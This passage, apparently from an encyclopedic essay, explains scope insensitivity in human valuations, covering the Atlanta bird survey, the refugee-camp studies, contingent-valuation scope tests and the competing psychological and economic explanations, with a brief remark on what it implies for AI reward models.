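# Scope insensitivity in human judgements of large-scale outcomes

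## What scope insensitivity is and how it is measured

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency of people's judgements to change little or not at all when the size of the outcome they are judging changes a great deal. This size, called the scope, may be a number of lives, animals or acres. The idea comes from environmental economics. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, traces it to a 1984 workshop where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that people in Ontario would pay only a little more to clean up all the province's lakes than to clean up those in one small district. Psychologists have since looked for the same tendency in charitable giving and judgements about disasters, and some philosophers use it to explain why people worry so little about human extinction.

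### The bird survey

The best-known evidence is a survey reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In the early summer of 1991, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. It described migratory ducks, geese and cranes that die after landing in open ponds of waste oil in the American Southwest. A proposed (in fact hypothetical) federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on in higher prices. After a reminder to think about income and expenses, each shopper wrote down the most that the household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for the netting. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 shoppers to each of three versions, which differed only in the scale of the deaths. The average offer was $80 among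 shoppers who read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 among those who read 20,000, and $88 among those who read 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups.

Exxon paid for the work. Its tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989. A court ruling the same year had made it easier for governments to claim compensation for lost nonuse value, which is what an animal or a place is worth to people apart from any use they make of it. No market records this value, so the governments were expected to base their claim on contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price. The answer is their willingness to pay. If willingness to pay did not depend on how many birds had died, it would be a poor basis for calculating damages.

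The authors wrote that Exxon imposed very few constraints and never implied that they should reconsider their findings. William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. The result still suited Exxon, the sponsor. Richard Carson, the survey's most thorough critic, also had an interest, because he had worked on Alaska's own study of the spill.

### Putting a number on it

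Scope elasticity makes results like these comparable. It is the percentage change in a valuation for a one per cent change in scope, and for two sizes of the same outcome the formula, with ln for the natural logarithm, is:

scope elasticity = ln(larger outcome's value ÷ smaller outcome's value) ÷ ln(larger scope ÷ smaller scope)

From 2,000 to 200,000 birds, the scope grows a hundredfold, so the elasticity is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(100), or 0.095 ÷ 4.605, which is about 0.02. An elasticity of 0 would have left the valuation at $80. An elasticity of 0.5 would have raised it to $800, and an elasticity of 1 would have raised it in proportion to the number of birds, to $8,000. Hardly any household could spend $8,000 a year on birds. For money answers, an elasticity of 1 is therefore a reference point, and a lower one doesn't prove a mistake, although 0.02 is far below 1.

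The averages rest on 855 of the 1,205 answers. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 206 people who gave no number, 95 who wrote zero for reasons that looked like a protest against the question, 18 whose offers were implausibly large (most of them above a quarter of their income) and 31 statistical outliers. The remaining answers still varied widely, with standard deviations of $132 to $187 around averages of about $80. Variation this large can hide a modest effect, and the researchers calculated that the differences in their preferred model would have become statistically significant with samples at least twice as large. That model put the three averages at $59, $59 and $71. A second model, which fitted less well, put them at $81, $80 and $123, but its elasticity is still only 0.09.

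Each version of the survey also described the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the birds' migration route: "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. The researchers included these shares because people in earlier focus groups had often worked out percentages for themselves. But the true shares are roughly 0.02, 0.2 and 2 per cent, so the wording hides most of the tenfold difference between the first two. Respondents who attended to the share and ignored the count would have seen the first two losses as tiny and the third as small.

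Desvousges and colleagues anticipated the related objection that people may care almost equally about all three losses because each is so small relative to the whole bird population. They replied that real oil spills kill birds in these numbers, and that a method that cannot distinguish between such spills is of little use in assessing damages. That is a fair answer for a court, but it leaves open whether the shoppers made any error.

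Carson also objected that the survey was a quick, self-administered questionnaire in a shopping mall, that many respondents were young, and that a few very large answers influenced the results. When he reanalysed a version of the data with the extremes trimmed, willingness to pay rose with the share of birds saved, by a statistically significant amount. But each additional percentage point of the population added only about $8.50 to a base of about $47, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the predicted payment by roughly 40 per cent. He conceded that even the trimmed averages did not rise at every step, and that anyone who accepts evidence from a mall survey should probably count this one as evidence of insensitivity.

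Carson had more success with a repeat of the survey. David Schkade and John Payne, also funded by Exxon, had given the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. Their average answers were $84, $62 and $122, with no significant difference. When Carson dropped the two largest answers, the averages rose in order, at $54, $62 and $88, which gives an elasticity of about 0.11. His own regression on the logarithm of the answers gives about 0.15. This is the result most favourable to his criticism and several times the original estimate, but it still implies that people would pay only roughly twice as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

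### Four patterns

Other patterns are easy to confuse with a flat response. In the table, imaginary raters use a scale from 0 to 100 to score programmes that save 100, 200 or 300 lives.

| Pattern | 100 lives | 200 lives | 300 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rising, with shrinking increments | 40 | 55 | 62 |
| Falling | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Contradictory: each programme rated alone | 65 | 60 | 55 |
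| Contradictory: the same programmes rated side by side | 40 | 60 | 80 |

In the flat row, the number of lives makes no difference to the score. The rater in the second row always prefers to save more people, but the second hundred lives add 15 points and the third hundred only 7. Psychologists use the term psychophysical numbing for this pattern, in which each additional life at risk adds less to the total response than the one before. A falling response is stranger because the larger programme gets a lower total score, not just a lower score per person. This is usually called compassion fade when the outcome is a number of victims and the response is concern or giving. The last two rows come from one rater, who ranks the smallest programme first when the programmes are judged separately and last when they are judged together. No single valuation of lives could produce both sets of scores,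 so anyone who wants to act on them has to decide which set to trust.

Desvousges and colleagues found something like a falling response in a companion survey on oil spills. Respondents offered $144 on average for local centres that would limit the damage from spills under 50,000 gallons. A separate group offered $95 for the same local centres plus regional ones to deal with larger spills. Carson pointed out a flaw in the questionnaire, which described the local centres as preventing 90 per cent of the damage from small spills but the regional ones as preventing only 75 per cent of the damage from large spills. The bigger programme may therefore have looked less effective, even though it included all of the smaller one.

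Ratings are harder to interpret than dollar amounts. On a scale that stops at 100, a rater who has given one programme 40 cannot give another a score a hundred times as high. A score of 80 also doesn't necessarily mean twice as good as 40. An elasticity calculated from such scores therefore has no clear meaning, although their order is still informative.

### Scope tests and question formats

Economists use a scope test to check whether stated values rise with scope. The test is external if different people value each size, as in the bird survey, and internal if the same people value several sizes. Kahneman argued that economists had overlooked scope insensitivity because they had relied on internal tests, in which a respondent can see that the second lake or the second thousand birds should be worth something extra. External tests remove that hint, but they need far larger samples to detect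 a difference of the same size because people differ so much in what they will pay.

This rests on a distinction between separate evaluation, in which a person judges one outcome alone, and joint evaluation, in which they judge several side by side. Someone who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year has nothing to compare the number with. In a foreword to the 2010 reprint of Desvousges and colleagues, co-author Kevin Boyle argued that external tests therefore set a standard people never have to meet in a shop, where they can see the alternatives on the same shelf.

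An internal test can present the two sizes separately. In *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) telephoned property owners in northern Wisconsin twice, two weeks apart. A person might value a population of 300 wolves in one call and 800 in the other, in either order. The team also recorded how much each person liked and knew about the smaller and the larger good. They reasoned that someone who likes the smaller good better, such as a person who prefers fewer wolves, can be expected to pay more for it, so a lower value for the larger good would not be a mistake.

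Passing a scope test does not require a large effect. As Carson stresses, economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size, so a survey with a large enough sample could pass with an elasticity of 0.02. Researchers still dispute whether a statistically significant effect can be too small. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) defend their own survey against the charge that its effect was too small.

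The adding-up test is stricter. It checks whether the value of a whole equals the value of one part plus the value of the rest once people have that part. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80 and saving 200,000 is worth $88, then people who already have the first 2,000 should offer only about $8 for the other 198,000. Nobody asked the shoppers in Atlanta that question. Carson objects that such tests depend on strong additional assumptions about people's preferences, which are unlikely to hold for the goods that these surveys usually cover.

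Results also depend on the elicitation method, which is how the researcher asks for the judgement. With an open-ended question, people name their own price. With a yes-or-no question, they accept or refuse a price set by the researcher. The researcher varies this price from person to person and estimates the average from the share who accept at each level. In other methods, people give a rating, choose between several options, or make a trade-off between numbers of people, such as how many injuries prevented would be as good as one death prevented.

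Yes-or-no and open-ended questions can produce very different results. In the oil-spill survey, 34 per cent of people asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year said yes, while only 3 per cent of those who named their own figure gave at least that much. The yes-or-no answers also did not establish the direction of the scope effect. One standard statistical curve gave averages of $240 for small spills and $354 for all spills, while another gave $208 and $124. The margins of error were too wide to establish either difference.

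Developers of AI systems collect judgements in some of the same forms. They show raters two answers from a language model and ask which is better, or ask for a score. They then fit a reward model, which predicts those choices or scores, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. On a short task, the rater can inspect the result, for instance by running code. With a long-horizon goal, such as lowering the risk of a pandemic over the next fifty years, success shows only after years or decades, which is too late for training. Raters have to judge a description of the plan and the number of people it would affect, much as the Atlanta shoppers had to judge from a few paragraphs about ponds and one figure that mattered. If raters' scores barely change with the number of people affected, the reward model can learn little about scale from them.

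Why the shoppers answered as they did is still disputed. One view is that people fail to register scale, because they respond to the thought of a bird in oil and barely to the number. Another is that surveys fail to convey scale and better ones succeed. Defenders of this view can cite Heberlein and colleagues, who counted only four outright failures among the 22 studies in Carson's review. A third view is that it can be perfectly reasonable to value each additional bird or life less than the one before.

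## The view that people respond to an image, not to a number

Psychologists explain answers like those of the Atlanta shoppers in two ways. In judgement by prototype, people value a mental picture of a typical case without taking the number of cases into account. The other explanation is diminishing sensitivity, in which people do respond to the number, but each additional case adds less to the value they give, a pattern called psychophysical numbing. Experiments can in principle tell the two apart, because as the number of cases grows, values should stay flat under judgement by prototype but keep rising, more and more slowly, under diminishing sensitivity.

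### From the question to the dollar figure

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) made the main case for judgement by prototype in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*. They argued that a stated price expresses an attitude, which is a tendency to like or dislike something to some degree. People form attitudes towards things as they picture them, so a different description of the same thing can change the attitude. For example, packaged meat can appeal more when it is labelled 95 per cent fat-free than when the same meat is labelled 5 per cent fat. Economists, by contrast, assume that preferences concern states of the world, so two descriptions of the same state must have the same value. An attitude can therefore be insensitive to a quantity that would have to affect a consistent preference.

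On this view, a reader of the bird survey pictures one of the deaths, perhaps a worn-out bird with oily feathers that cannot get free. This bird is a prototype, a typical member that stands in for the whole category. The picture arouses a feeling, and the reader looks for a dollar figure to match its strength. The number of birds is a fact about the category and not about the bird in the picture, so the reader can choose a dollar figure without considering that number, unless something draws attention to it. The reader would picture the same bird for 2,000 deaths as for 200,000. According to *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, information that arouses no feeling lacks meaning for people, and they leave it out of their judgements. A bare count would be information of this kind.

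People also have trouble matching a feeling to a dollar figure. When psychologists ask people to assign numbers to the loudness of tones without giving them a reference tone, people roughly agree on the ratios but choose very different units, so one person's 10 may be another's 200. Kahneman and colleagues argued that willingness to pay works the same way, since nobody tells respondents how many dollars correspond to a given amount of concern. Two shoppers who offered $10 and $200 for the nets might have felt equally sorry for the birds, which would help explain why the answers in Atlanta varied so much.

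Their evidence that a shared feeling lies behind such answers includes a study of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum. Each visitor judged some of 37 public problems, such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon, on one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support for a remedy, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. All four measures ranked the problems in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 would be an identical order. But differences between the problems explained only 4 per cent of the variation in dollar offers, against 8 to 16 per cent for the other three measures, as one would expect if each person had their own scale for converting feeling into dollars.

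Another study found similar results with 899 adults eligible for jury service, who read about firms that were liable for injuries caused by their products. Some people rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, others rated how severely it deserved punishment, and others set punitive damages in dollars. The ranking by median award correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and at 0.92 with the ranking by deserved punishment. A theory of attitudes can explain why these dollar answers are so similar to offers to save falcons, but an economic theory of what consumers want can't, because a juror who sets damages isn't buying anything.

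The correlations show that prices follow feelings when people compare different causes, but not how a price responds when the cause stays the same and only the number changes. Nor did anyone check whether the Atlanta shoppers had pictured a bird. Kahneman and colleagues filled the gap mainly by analogy with other judgements in which people neglect the size of a set, a pattern they call extension neglect. For example, people who draw conclusions from a sample give too little weight to its size. Similarly, people who have held a hand in cold water judge the episode by a typical moment and largely ignore how long it lasted. Adding a stretch of milder pain at the end makes the episode seem less bad, although it increases the total pain.

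They also collected surveys with results like those from Atlanta. Residents of four western American states offered only 28 per cent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one, a scope elasticity of about 0.06. People in the United Kingdom offered 29 per cent more for a programme that would prevent three times as many road injuries, an elasticity of about 0.23. In a laboratory study by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved had no effect on willingness to pay.

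From this, Kahneman and colleagues concluded that insensitivity to scope is inevitable in such surveys, and that it is naive to hope that better instructions or more information will remove it. Their own theory supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. In that theory, people neglect the size of a set unless something directs their attention to it, and a questionnaire can do that.

### What the thousandth life adds

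Diminishing sensitivity comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that a stimulus has to grow by a fixed percentage before people notice a change, so a candle that transforms a dark room makes no visible difference in a bright one. S. S. Stevens later found that a power function describes many sensations well:

felt magnitude = k × (actual magnitude)^β

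Here k is a constant that sets the units, and the exponent β is usually below 1. For brightness and loudness, β is about a third. The exponent is also the scope elasticity, which is the same at every point on the curve.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, proposed that people respond to lives in the same way. They cite an experiment in which people's impressions of war death tolls followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32. A war that killed nine times as many people as another would seem only about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give three times, which would need an exponent of 0.5.) If the value of saving lives followed the same curve, saving 1,000 people would be worth about nine times as much as saving one, and the thousandth life would add about 0.3 per cent as much value as the first.

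However, the experiment measured how large a war seemed, not how much its victims mattered. The exponent also depended heavily on presentation. When the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, it rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size grew almost in proportion to the casualty figure.

A similar curve appears in prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Its value function relates subjective value to gains and losses from a reference point, and is steep near that point and flatter further out. The value people place on saving lives therefore depends heavily on their reference point. If they count up from zero lives saved, saving 1,000 people has the same value however many are in danger. If they think of a rescue as reducing a death toll, they start far out on the flat part of the curve,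 and saving 1,000 people is worth less when the toll is larger. With an exponent of 0.32, cutting a toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would be worth about 18 times as much as cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000.

Paul Slovic has studied this curve for more than 25 years. In *Valuing life* (2024), he recalls running to Tversky to tell him "This is terrible", because a life that is so important when it is the only one at risk loses value when others are at risk too. Slovic compares concern for lives with sight and hearing. Being able to see a faint light, or being willing to go to great lengths for one child, helps survival, but neither response can keep growing in proportion to the amount of light or the number of lives. He thinks people who reason carefully would value each life equally, or value each one even more when further deaths would wipe out a people or a species.

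Some of his examples go beyond the power function. He writes that people are unlikely to feel more concerned about six children in need than about five, and that the response may level off altogether. A power function never levels off. With an exponent of 0.32, twice as many lives always produce a response about 25 per cent larger, whether the doubling is from one to two or from one million to two million. (Slovic also believes that concern can fall as numbers rise, which neither a ceiling nor a power function would predict.)

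### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested diminishing sensitivity by holding the number of lives saved constant and changing the number in danger. Their first study took place in the summer of 1994, when more than a million people had fled the war in Rwanda. They asked 54 American undergraduates to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country with four programmes to consider. One would improve roads, and another would create jobs. The other two would each save 4,500 lives by supplying clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

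The students compared the programmes in pairs, but never the two water programmes with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favour the water programme over its domestic rival, the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the large camp −0.20, a small but statistically significant difference. When asked directly which camp's lives it was better to save, 44 per cent of the students chose the small camp, 14 per cent the large one, and 42 per cent neither. Those who chose neither had still favoured the small camp in the earlier comparisons (0.93 against 0.41), although this difference fell just short of significance.

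A student might have had good reasons to prefer the small camp, because in a large one scarce water could start a riot or cholera could spread again more easily. But only one student mentioned riots, and of the seven who mentioned contagion, several gave it as a reason to help the larger camp.

A second study, with 162 students, produced a much larger effect. Each student considered eight scenarios in which their country could send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The researchers varied the size of the camp, the amount of aid it already had and the chance that the equipment would work. They excluded from the analysis the 17 per cent of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The rest rated the benefit of sending it at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and chose to send it in 93 per cent of the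 small-camp cases and 59 per cent of the large-camp cases. Cutting the chance that the equipment would work from 100 to 60 per cent, which removes two-fifths of the expected lives saved, lowered the rating by only 0.34.

But the wording gave the students another reason to prefer small camps. Each scenario stated how far the plane would raise the share of clean water that victims were receiving. The share rose from 5 to 50 per cent or from 50 to 95 per cent in a small camp, and from 5 to 7 per cent or from 93 to 95 per cent in a large one. The introduction gave the figure of 1,500 lives. Students who went by the improvement in percentage points would have strongly favoured the small camps even if they were not numb to large numbers.

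The timing of the aid can help separate the two explanations. If 1,500 people are 2 per cent of the victims in a large camp, the camp has 75,000 victims. On a curve with an exponent of 0.32, aid that reduces the unprotected from 5,250 to 3,750 is worth more than six times as much as aid that reduces them from 71,250 to 69,750. Both reductions are 2 percentage points. The students did rate late aid higher, but only by 0.46 points across all the camps, and they were no more willing to send it. Ratings on a scale that stops at 8 can't confirm or rule out a ratio of six. Still, timing had a weak effect and camp size a strong one, which suggests that the students were mostly responding to percentages. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also treats the study as evidence that people care about the proportion of victims they can help.

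In the third study, 165 students played the head of a charitable foundation and decided how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. The disease killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year, and each student gave an answer for all three. About 65 per cent required more lives to be saved when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement rose from 9,000 to 60,000 to 100,000. Another 28 per cent gave the same figure each time, and their median was only 100 lives.

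In his 2024 essay, Slovic uses the figures of 9,000 and 100,000 to calculate that the students implicitly valued a life at $1,111 when 15,000 people were at risk and at $100 when 290,000 were. His calculation covers only the students whose requirements rose. By the same arithmetic, those who gave a constant answer valued a life at about $100,000. Some of the students whose requirements rose may have been judging how well the treatment worked more than the lives it saved, since a drug that helps 9,000 of 290,000 patients doesn't seem very effective.

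The same students then saw the expected results of three treatments side by side and ranked them. The treatments would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, or 20,000 of 290,000. More than 60 per cent now ranked them by the number of lives saved and only about 16 per cent by the proportion. Most people could evidently use the number once they had comparable figures.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*, using five new samples with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In two repeats of the study with the planes, people again preferred small camps. The effect sizes, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that camp size explains once other effects are set aside, were 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 originally. In three repeats of the study with roads and jobs, people instead preferred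 to save the same number of lives in the larger camp. These effects were 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, compared with 0.14 in favour of the smaller camp in the original study.

With samples this large, the reversal is hard to dismiss as chance. A general numbness to large numbers would not produce it, but a response to percentages might, because the study with the planes printed the percentages and the study with roads and jobs left people to work them out. People who didn't work them out may have taken the larger camp as a sign of greater need. Ziano and colleagues list the comparison procedure among several possible causes.

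### Feeling and calculation

If an image produces a feeling and the feeling determines how much people will pay, then people who calculate should respond to scope more than people who rely on feeling. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) tested this prediction. The Association for Psychological Science describes one experiment from this line of work, in which people said how much they would donate to save either one or four pandas. One group saw appealing pictures that encouraged them to rely on feeling. Across Hsee and Rottenstreich's studies, the valuations of people who relied on feeling jumped between nothing and something but hardly changed between a little and a lot. The valuations of people who calculated were closer to a straight line.

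A replication supports the prediction but suggests that the effect is small. Feldman and Tam (2021), in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, repeated a study that compared music books, which arouse feeling, with cash. The monetary value of the reward again mattered less for the music books. The difference explained about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in the original. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome for *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* as mixed.

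Chang and Pham (2014), in *Scope Insensitive Today but Not Tomorrow (or Yesterday)*, argue that people rely on feelings mainly for decisions about the present, and that people are insensitive to scope only in those decisions. If they are right, the thought of a dying bird should distract people from the number of birds more when the birds are dying now than when they will die in ten years.

### A flat line or a curve

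The bird survey fits judgement by prototype much better than it fits the curve for war deaths. Each prediction in the table starts at the $80 that people offered for 2,000 birds.

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by prototype | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Diminishing sensitivity, exponent 0.32 | $80 | $167 | $349 |
| Proportional | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Average offer in Atlanta | $80 | $78 | $88 |

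Each average had a margin of error of about $20, so a rise to $349 would have been obvious. An exponent of 0.02 would fit, but it is so far below any exponent found in the psychophysical experiments that the comparison with light and sound no longer explains much.

In other results, willingness to pay rises with the number, but much less than proportionally. Kahneman and colleagues discuss a survey about the risk from chlorinated drinking water, in which a 600-fold increase in deaths raised willingness to pay from $3.78 to $15.23. The elasticity is about 0.22, close to the 0.23 for road injuries. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people could see from the row of zeros that the smallest risk was tiny. On this reading, people neglect a number completely only when they can't tell whether it is large, as with the birds.

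However, a rising average doesn't prove that anyone's sensitivity diminishes. One donor might go by feeling and give $20 for any number of pandas, while another calculates and gives $5 per panda. Their average donation is $12.50 for one panda and $20 for four, an elasticity of about 0.34, although neither donor's valuation follows a power function. Hsee and Rottenstreich make a similar suggestion about why so many value functions flatten out. Testing this would require larger numbers. At 100 and 400 pandas, the donor who calculates accounts for most of the average and the elasticity is close to 1, whereas a power function would keep it at 0.34.

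Even where the curve is real, it may come mostly from experience rather than from the limits of the senses. According to a model in a British Academy article, people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most fatal events kill few people, so differences between small tolls seem larger than differences between huge ones. The model predicts that the curve will vary between countries depending on the disasters people are used to, whereas a fixed property of perception would not vary in this way.

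An unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Ritov does not fit the simple form of either mechanism. They told people that the population of a species in a coastal preserve had fallen by some percentage, and varied both the appeal of the species and the size of the decline. Some people rated the importance of the problem, and others said how much of a $40 donation they would redirect to that species. If only the prototype counted, the size of the decline would have made no difference. If people multiplied the value of an animal by some function of the loss, even a strongly curved one, the gap between popular and unpopular species would have widened as the losses grew. Instead, on both measures, a larger decline added about the same amount for every species. People seem to have treated the size of the loss as a separate reason to help, in addition to the appeal of the species.

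## The view that weak surveys produce weak responses to scale

Survey economists accept that people's answers sometimes barely change with scale, but they blame the questionnaire. Carson argued that researchers can usually avoid this problem by describing the good clearly, testing the wording beforehand and interviewing people carefully, whereas Kahneman and colleagues thought it inevitable in such surveys. On Carson's account, insensitivity to scale usually means that respondents were pricing something other than what the researcher intended.

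### How a questionnaire can hide scale

Respondents seldom ask what a vague question means, and instead fill in the missing details themselves. Someone asked briefly by telephone about the lakes in one district may take the question to be about clean lakes in general, and so give much the same answer as a neighbour asked about the whole province. A label can have a similar effect. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, collected 13 explanations from earlier research for answers that barely change with scale. They cite a forest survey in which people became less sensitive to the amount of protection when the questionnaire used the words "natural park".

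Even a clearly described programme can get misleading responses if people doubt it will happen. Suppose a programme is worth $40 to someone and a programme twice the size is worth $80, but they give the smaller one a 90 per cent chance of happening and the larger one only 40 per cent. They might reasonably offer $36 for the first and $32 for the second. Carson suspects this happened in Richard Ready's survey about Kentucky's horse farms, where people put a lower value on preserving all the farms than on preserving 75 per cent of them. Ready thought that respondents found total preservation implausible.

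Other goods come in bundles that a researcher can't split in a questionnaire. In Carson's example, five endangered species share a habitat. The researcher tells one group that buying the land will protect all five species, and another group that it will protect two. People in the second group may reason that buying the land will protect the other three too. If so, both groups are valuing the same outcome, and it is reasonable for them to offer the same amount.

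If Carson is right, fixing a weak survey should make the answers vary with scale, and he cites cases where it did. A pilot study on informing anglers about toxic chemicals in fish found no difference between the value of a complete programme and a partial one. After the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand, a difference appeared. Such cases support Carson, but they would be stronger evidence if researchers had randomly assigned people to the old and new versions. A researcher who keeps revising a survey until the answers differ may also find a difference by chance.

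Lopes and Kipperberg looked for the same causes in their own data. They asked separate groups of Norwegians what they would pay to prevent a small, medium, large or very large oil spill in the Arctic. Of the six comparisons between groups, only the one between the small spill (1,086 kroner) and the very large spill (1,869 kroner) showed a statistically significant difference. The response to scale became clearer when the researchers allowed for how likely each person thought it that the prevention would work, excluded some people because of their answers to follow-up questions, and assumed diminishing value. They made these adjustments after the survey, so the improvement is mainly a reason to run a new test.

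### Budgets and diminishing value

Even a perfect questionnaire could produce answers that change fairly little with scale if people want only so much of a good. Lopes and Kipperberg describe a survey on conserving the giant panda in which people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. A researcher who compared 200 hectares with 400 would find no sensitivity to scope, even though the same people cared about area when it was small. Economists call this decline in the value of each extra unit diminishing marginal utility. The resulting curve can look just like one caused by psychophysical numbing, but here the extra land really is worth less to the person.

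Limited budgets can also make answers less sensitive to scale. People commit most of their income to rent, food and loans, so they may have little left for good causes. A household with $100 a year to spare that offers $80 to save 2,000 birds can't offer more than $100 to save 200,000, so its scope elasticity is at most 0.05, however much it cares about the additional birds.

A tight budget could explain the averages in the bird survey, but it fits the other evidence poorly. The median offer was only $25, and Atlanta shoppers in the companion survey on oil spills offered $144 on average for the local centres. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch wrote in 1992 that typical offers in such surveys were far too small for wealth to restrict them much. A tight budget is a better explanation when people already offer large amounts for the smallest programme.

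### The Ontario lakes and the purchase of moral satisfaction

Kahneman and Knetsch also repeated Kahneman's claim about the lakes of Ontario, describing the offer for the whole province as "only slightly higher" than the offer for the small district of Muskoka. Critics of contingent valuation came to cite the result routinely. Carson later estimated the two averages from the graph that Kahneman had presented in the 1980s and found that the offer for the whole province was about 50 per cent higher. Neither publication had reported a statistical test, and the data came from a short telephone survey that gave respondents very little information about the lakes or how anyone would protect them.

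Carson is right that 50 per cent is more than "slightly higher", but it is still a weak response to a large change in scope. The scope elasticity would be 0.18 if Muskoka held one in ten of Ontario's lakes, and 0.09 if it held one in a hundred. His rereading refutes the claim that people ignored the difference, but it does not explain why they responded so little.

Kahneman and Knetsch answered that people in these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. They borrowed the term "warm glow" from the economist James Andreoni, who had used it for the pleasure donors get from giving, apart from what the gift achieves. If respondents are paying for that pleasure, they will get about as much of it from a small programme as from a large one, or from a different worthy cause.

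Their own telephone survey seemed to support this. They asked three groups about three categories of public service, each supposedly part of the one before. Each group first made an offer for a different category, then said how much of it should go to any narrower categories. The table gives the average offers.

| | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
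| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The first amounts people offered were similar, at $136, $152 and $123, although environmental services should include everything else on the list. People who heard about rescue equipment first valued it at $123, while those who reached it last valued it at $14.

Carson disputes both readings. Nobody had told the first group that environmental services included preparing for disasters, so they had no reason to offer more than the second group did. Economists also expect people to value an item such as rescue equipment less when they already have a package of similar things. But this theory predicts only a fall in value, so a fall to $100 would have fitted it as well as a fall to $14. With about 70 people in each group, the survey is also too small to show whether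 the opening offers really were equal.

Carson's more basic objection to the moral satisfaction explanation is that motives hardly matter as long as a person would actually pay. Another economist, Glenn Harrison, similarly remarked that he called his own utility "jolly" and that Kahneman and Knetsch could call theirs what they liked. Carson also points out that Andreoni's theory concerns voluntary gifts and includes no warm glow from anonymous taxes. The shoppers in Atlanta would have paid through higher prices, which is not much like giving to charity.

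The motive matters, however, to anyone who wants to use the answers. If people offer $80 to feel that they have helped, the offer can be sincere and still be useless for working out how much worse one oil spill is than another.

### The wilderness areas

The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues, funded by Exxon, asked separate groups of people what they would pay to protect one of three wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountains: Washakie (0.7 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) or Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million). They found no significant difference between the three sets of answers (p = 0.42) and concluded that people were insensitive to scope.

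Their statistical test ignored the order of the areas by size. Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a line to the same data and found that offers rose significantly with acreage (p = 0.01). The line predicts $23 for the smallest area and $59 for the largest, a larger proportional increase than in the acreage. But the line is based on only three areas, which may differ in fame or scenery as well as size.

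A more informative comparison from the same survey is between the average of $28.54 that people offered to protect Selway-Bitterroot alone and the $78.90 they offered to protect all 57 areas in the region. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is far larger than the 28 per cent gap that Kahneman and colleagues reported between one area and 57. Selway-Bitterroot has about a tenth of the total acreage, so the elasticity is 0.44 if people were thinking of acres, or 0.25 if they were thinking of the number of areas. Carson counts the result as a clear rejection of scope insensitivity, which is correct if insensitivity means no response at all.

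### Why passing a scope test proves little

In 1993 a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reported to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on whether contingent valuation was reliable enough for damage claims. According to Chapman and colleagues, the panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Many researchers took this to mean that a survey had to show a statistically significant difference in answers between two sizes of the good. A year later, according to Lopes and Kipperberg, the panel explained that it had instead objected to surveys whose answers were implausibly unresponsive to scope, and warned that significance tests could mislead on that point.

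Suppose that offers vary as widely as they did in Atlanta, with a standard deviation of about $150. A researcher would then need about 5,500 people for each version of the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the average offer from $80 to $88 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 220 would be enough to detect a rise from $80 to $120. A survey with only 70 people in each group would usually fail to detect even this larger rise, so the result depends heavily on how many people the researcher could afford to interview.

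### Adding up the parts

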